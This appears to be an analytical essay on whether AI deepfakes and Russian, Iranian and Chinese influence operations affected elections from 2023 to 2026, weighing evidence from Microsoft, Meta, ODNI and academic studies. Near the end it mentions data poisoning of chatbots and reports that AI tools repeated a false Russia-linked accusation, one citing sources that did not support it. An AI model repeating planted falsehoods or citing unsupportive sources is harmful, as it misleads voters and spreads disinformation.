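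These results do not show that anyone broke the accord, which had lapsed more than a year before. Several of the fakes probably fell outside its definition anyway, because an anonymous man at a drop box is not a candidate or an official and does not give false voting instructions. Signing also did not predict which companies would improve. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed, but after 2024 one tightened its safeguards and the other two loosened theirs. The most detailed findings concern those three companies and xAI, so they reveal little about Microsoft. Its AI tools did repeat falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate that autumn, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

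The tests also complicate the critics' preference for law. Since August 2026, California has required companies to embed provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. Yet when Ahmed (2026) ran follow-up tests for *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, most chatbots did not check for this data. As Norden explained to Hendrix, the law does not require companies to make the data readable by other companies' tools. A joint agreement could close that gap, and the accord's fifth step had pointed towards one by asking companies to explore sharing tools and signals.

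### What would settle the dispute

Nobody disputes that Microsoft and other companies did useful things in 2024. People disagree about whether a promise that outsiders can't check changes a company's behaviour, or whether the company does roughly what it would have done anyway and reports it as progress.

An early experiment suggests a way to test whether the companies kept their promise. For *Fake Image Factories*, a March 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers gave 40 election prompts to each of four image generators and got disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts. The rate was highest, at 65%, for Midjourney, the only one whose maker had not signed the accord. This implies a combined rate of about 33% for the other three (ChatGPT Plus, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator). But the accord was only weeks old, so it can hardly explain a gap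 that large. Companies that were already more careful may have been more willing to sign.

Repeating those 40 prompts on the same products at the end of 2024 and again in 2026 would have been a fairer test. If the three signatories had improved more than Midjourney while the accord ran, then got worse after it lapsed, Leichtman would have his proof. The platforms would need a different measure: how many election fakes people reported, how many each platform removed and how quickly, and how many removals it reversed on appeal. Microsoft should have those numbers for its reporting page.

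## How far AI fakes and foreign operations affected the 2024 elections

People who tracked foreign operations, counted fakes or studied political persuasion found no 2024 election that an AI fake had clearly decided, but they disagree about how much that proves. The evidence on votes comes from their work, because removal figures would show only how platforms dealt with election fakes.

### What Russia, Iran and China did

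An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort, often by a state, to sway opinion in another country. Microsoft employs dozens of people at its Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) to track such operations. Smith (2024) described the team's findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee 48 days before the American vote, in *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*. MTAC had found that Russian operations mostly attacked Kamala Harris, Iranian ones tended to oppose Donald Trump, and Chinese ones stirred up discord without clearly favouring either candidate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gave a similar account of the three governments' preferences in *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024).

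The Russian videos that Smith described drew large audiences. In May, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 released a staged video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. Some international news outlets reported that it came from Ukraine, and it received several million impressions. The group turned to Harris once she joined the race. A video from late August showed people posing as her supporters assaulting a supposed Trump supporter, and it received at least five million impressions. Another, in September, falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run. An impression usually means one display of a post on a screen, so five million impressions could come from far fewer people. Smith did not say how many of those people were American voters.

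Smith's main Iranian example began in June, when Iranian hackers broke into an American political operative's personal account and used it to send a deceptive email to a presidential campaign staffer. Microsoft's software blocked the email, but in August the company found that the same hackers had broken into more accounts belonging to people linked to a presidential candidate.

Chinese operators ran fake accounts that asked followers what they thought of a candidate or a policy. Most of the accounts posed as conservative American voters. Smith suggested the operators may have been studying how Americans think. The operators' original memes had mostly failed in the previous election cycle, so they switched to short clips taken from mainstream news. Some clips attacking the Biden administration got hundreds of thousands of views.

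None of these cases depended on a deepfake, although all three countries used AI. Clint Watts, who runs MTAC, said his team had logged hundreds of instances in 14 months, according to The Washington Times (2024). An ODNI official said in Good Morning America's *Russia and Iran using AI to influence US election* that Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran used AI to produce Spanish-language material on immigration, according to Benzinga's *Russia, Iran Overcome Language Barriers to Spread Disinformation to Voters*. ODNI concluded in *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign operations but had not revolutionised them.

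Watts said the Russian groups had all tried deepfakes, then gone back to "bread-and-butter, small video manipulations", because subtle changes to real footage worked better than video made entirely with AI. Viewers who have watched a politician for years can tell when a fake looks slightly wrong, and Watts called audiences "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds". People were easier to fool when alone. He also thought fake audio was easier to make than fake video and had more effect, especially during a crisis.

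Hutson had similarly distinguished public deception from one-to-one deception at Aspen that July. Watts's account gives her remark some support, since his team had watched many such fakes circulate. But a team that tracks fakes learns most about the ones somebody caught, so a deepfake that a crowd accepted as real might never have reached Microsoft's list.

Officials could also respond quickly. On 31 October, a 20-second video appeared on X in which a man who called himself a Haitian immigrant said he would vote for Harris several times in two Georgia counties. According to PBS's *U.S. intelligence officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia*, the Associated Press checked two of the IDs he held up and found they matched no registered voter in either county. Georgia's secretary of state called the video "obviously fake" that night. The next day ODNI (2024), the FBI and the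 federal cybersecurity agency attributed it to Russian influence actors.

### The evidence for a small effect

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, published in December 2024 by Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. He reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms in the periods around 11 major elections. He called the impact of such content "modest and limited in scope". In the month before the American vote, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates. Meta also removed about 20 covert influence operations that year and said most of the networks it had disrupted struggled to build real audiences.

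The 1% figure probably understates AI's share of political misinformation, because it appears to compare AI content on political and social topics with misinformation on every topic. Clegg also noted that Russia-linked videos about the American election were appearing on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps, so Meta's numbers may have stayed low partly because the operators went elsewhere. The refused requests show heavy demand for images of politicians, but not how many users wanted to deceive anyone or how many tried another tool.

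In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every entry in WIRED magazine's database of known AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. Some entries were chatbots' wrong answers rather than deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether each case was meant to deceive people and found no such intent in 39 of the 78. One California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

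Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated the cost of making something similar to each deceptive item without AI, by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated actually featured a hired actor. They argued that false stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with them, and that these people have plenty of such stories to choose from. They cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education group, in which cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI content during the US election.

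Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimate is convincing for a single fake. The audio in the fake Biden call cost $150, and an impersonator might have charged about the same. The estimate is less convincing for an operation that needs a hundred versions in several languages by the next morning. They reply that the hard part was always getting people to see false material, and that AI does not make this cheaper.

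*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason why there were few deceptive fakes. The researchers found that influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. If this is right, the low numbers for 2024 are less reassuring about foreign operators, who work under false names and have little reputation to protect.

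*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a later review, covered more countries and also drew on decades of research on persuasion. It cited a study of WhatsApp in India that found AI content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages, or about 1%. Other researchers had found 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. The review also cited an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another study, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with hardly any effect. A stray deepfake should have little effect too, since even well-funded campaigns struggle to change votes.

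That argument is strong for fakes that try to change people's opinion of a candidate but weaker for false information about the election itself. A voter who is falsely told that a candidate has withdrawn may stay at home without liking that candidate any less. Simon and Altay themselves observe that people quickly accept simple news, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, from sources they trust. They conclude that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" on elections but leaves room for subtler ones, and they ask for much better data.

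### Slovakia and other harms

The best-known counterexample is Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. It was crude. The International Press Institute (IPI) described poor sound over a still image of the pair, with their supposed words in subtitles. Both immediately denied it was real and fact-checkers backed them, but Slovak law forbids the media to discuss election developments just before a vote. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. Some commentators called it the first election that deepfakes had swung.

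De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, thought this was too simple. Exit polls had probably understated Fico's support because many of his distrustful voters would not talk to pollsters. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in the country since at least 2010. Many people were therefore ready to vote for Fico whether or not they heard the recording.

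But the same distrust would have made a recording about electoral fraud easier to believe. De Nadal and Jančárik also pointed out that the clip seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, a messaging app, and that prominent politicians shared it. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further and argues that the audio played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters to the polls. Its analysis is openly speculative, because the data were not available in early 2024. Settling the matter would require knowing who heard the clip and what they would have done if they hadn't heard it.

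Fakes can also do harm without changing a result. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, monitored elections throughout 2024 and found no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any outcome. Stockwell gave two main reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. There were few such fakes compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who watched the fakes often already agreed with their message.

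He then listed other damage. Some voters could no longer tell whether election material was real. People made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it left them distressed. Stockwell feared, as Hutson did in Paris, that it would put women off standing. One British candidate's profile picture looked edited with AI, so people wrongly decided the candidacy was fake and abused the candidate online.

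The institute found more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The researchers tracked how three prominent deepfakes spread. A parody of Harris peaked after Elon Musk shared it, and its ten most influential sharers were all well-known figures with right-leaning views. Another video made a Secret Service agent appear to smirk during the assassination attempt on Trump. Three of the ten most influential accounts that spread it belonged to news organisations and a fourth to a fact-checker. These four accounts reported that the video was fake, but probably showed it to many people who would otherwise have missed it.

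In a survey quoted in the same summary, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This is poor evidence that deepfakes changed votes, because people are bad at judging what influenced them and may have counted a fake that only confirmed their choice. The institute's researchers thought deepfakes usually confirmed choices voters had already made.

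They worried more about local races. Stockwell argued that voters may have weaker opinions about local candidates, and that fewer fact-checkers and election security officials watch those contests. The American report had already found AI falsehoods about candidates down to the local level. A fake sent by private message or phone to voters in one town might never reach a journalist or a national database.

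### Why nobody has measured the effect

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, criticised both the early alarm and the later relief. They and their colleagues at New York University tried to build a full archive of AI use in American political communication, including state and local races. They asked political consultants for examples but received very few. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's advertising libraries by hand for the small grey line "digitally created", because the downloadable data did not record which advertisements used AI. They collected 71 examples, many already famous.

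WIRED's collection of 78 cases contains only fakes that someone noticed and reported, so it tends to miss the most convincing ones and anything sent privately. Although 39 of the cases were not deceptive, this does not mean that half of all political AI content was harmless. Comparisons with cheapfakes have a similar problem if AI fakes are harder to recognise.

Researchers rarely know who saw even a well-known fake. A view count does not distinguish an undecided voter in Pennsylvania from a journalist in Paris, or show whether one person watched the clip three times. CREST's *Disinformation*, from a British centre for research on security threats, reports that direct exposure to influence operations is tiny in the United States, so any large effect would have to come indirectly. News outlets, for example, spread the staged effigy video. But exposure may be quite different in other countries,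 and the Brennan Center notes that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 American election became clear only years later.

The vote itself also depends on party loyalty, prices, the candidates and much else. Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion by AI would have left traces, such as results that differed sharply from the polls. That is true of a large national effect. But a fake that kept 300 of a candidate's supporters at home would decide the election if the candidate lost by 200 votes. In a district where 40,000 people vote, this would reduce turnout by less than one percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would show nothing unusual.

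Researchers could sometimes measure a fake's effect better. Anyone with the list of numbers that received the fake Biden call could compare those voters' turnout with that of similar voters who got no call. With more than 9,000 numbers, a drop in turnout of one or two percentage points would probably be detectable. No such list exists of the people who saw a video on X. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* notes that there is no agreed framework for measuring what foreign operations achieve.

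In November 2024, six days after the American vote, GZERO attributed to Hutson the claim that deepfakes had not significantly altered electoral outcomes. The claim fits the evidence if it means that nobody had found a result that a deepfake changed. It goes too far as a statement about every election that year, and nobody could have done the work to establish that so soon. Smith had been more careful in September, when he told senators that Microsoft had not "to date, seen impactful use of AI" in the American campaign and that the company did not know what was planned for the remaining weeks.

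Whether Hutson was right at Aspen that state attacks "haven't been that effective" depends on what counts as an effect. She spoke in July, before Storm-1516 released its videos about Harris. Those operations clearly got attention, but there is no comparable evidence that they won votes.

### Elections since 2024

During Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled. It urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly won, though she may still have lost votes because of the fake. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, said a similar fake in a British election "will move a significant amount of votes" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). His claim is a forecast, but the research on advertising applies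 least to this kind of fake.

The commission had tested a way to catch such fakes during local elections in May 2026. An AI system scanned about three million posts and flagged 147, of which human reviewers judged ten "really quite misleading", or about one in every 300,000 posts scanned. Ten is a minimum, because the reviewers checked only the flagged posts. Rangarajan said the fakes had no giant effect. The commission now aims to warn candidates within three hours, before a fake can go viral.

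Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, also reported attempts to reduce turnout in that year's elections, as well as more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. Another new concern was data poisoning, which means planting false material online for chatbots to absorb.

Something close to this happened in Texas on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, when a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the video was probably AI-generated and that independent researchers had traced it to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar lie in 2024 about Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in the first day, before X suspended the account.

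Almost 24 hours after the video came out, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the council's analysis, explained that reliable information about a brand-new accusation may not exist yet, so a chatbot has little except the lie to draw on. She was unsure whether the Russians had targeted chatbots or simply benefited from them.

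Brandt also argued that chatbots could spread the story to a far larger audience than a social media post could. NewsGuard's test does not establish that, because it recorded the tools' answers, not how many voters asked. But the episode weakens the reassurance that Watts and Hutson took from crowds, because a person who asks Copilot gets the answer alone.
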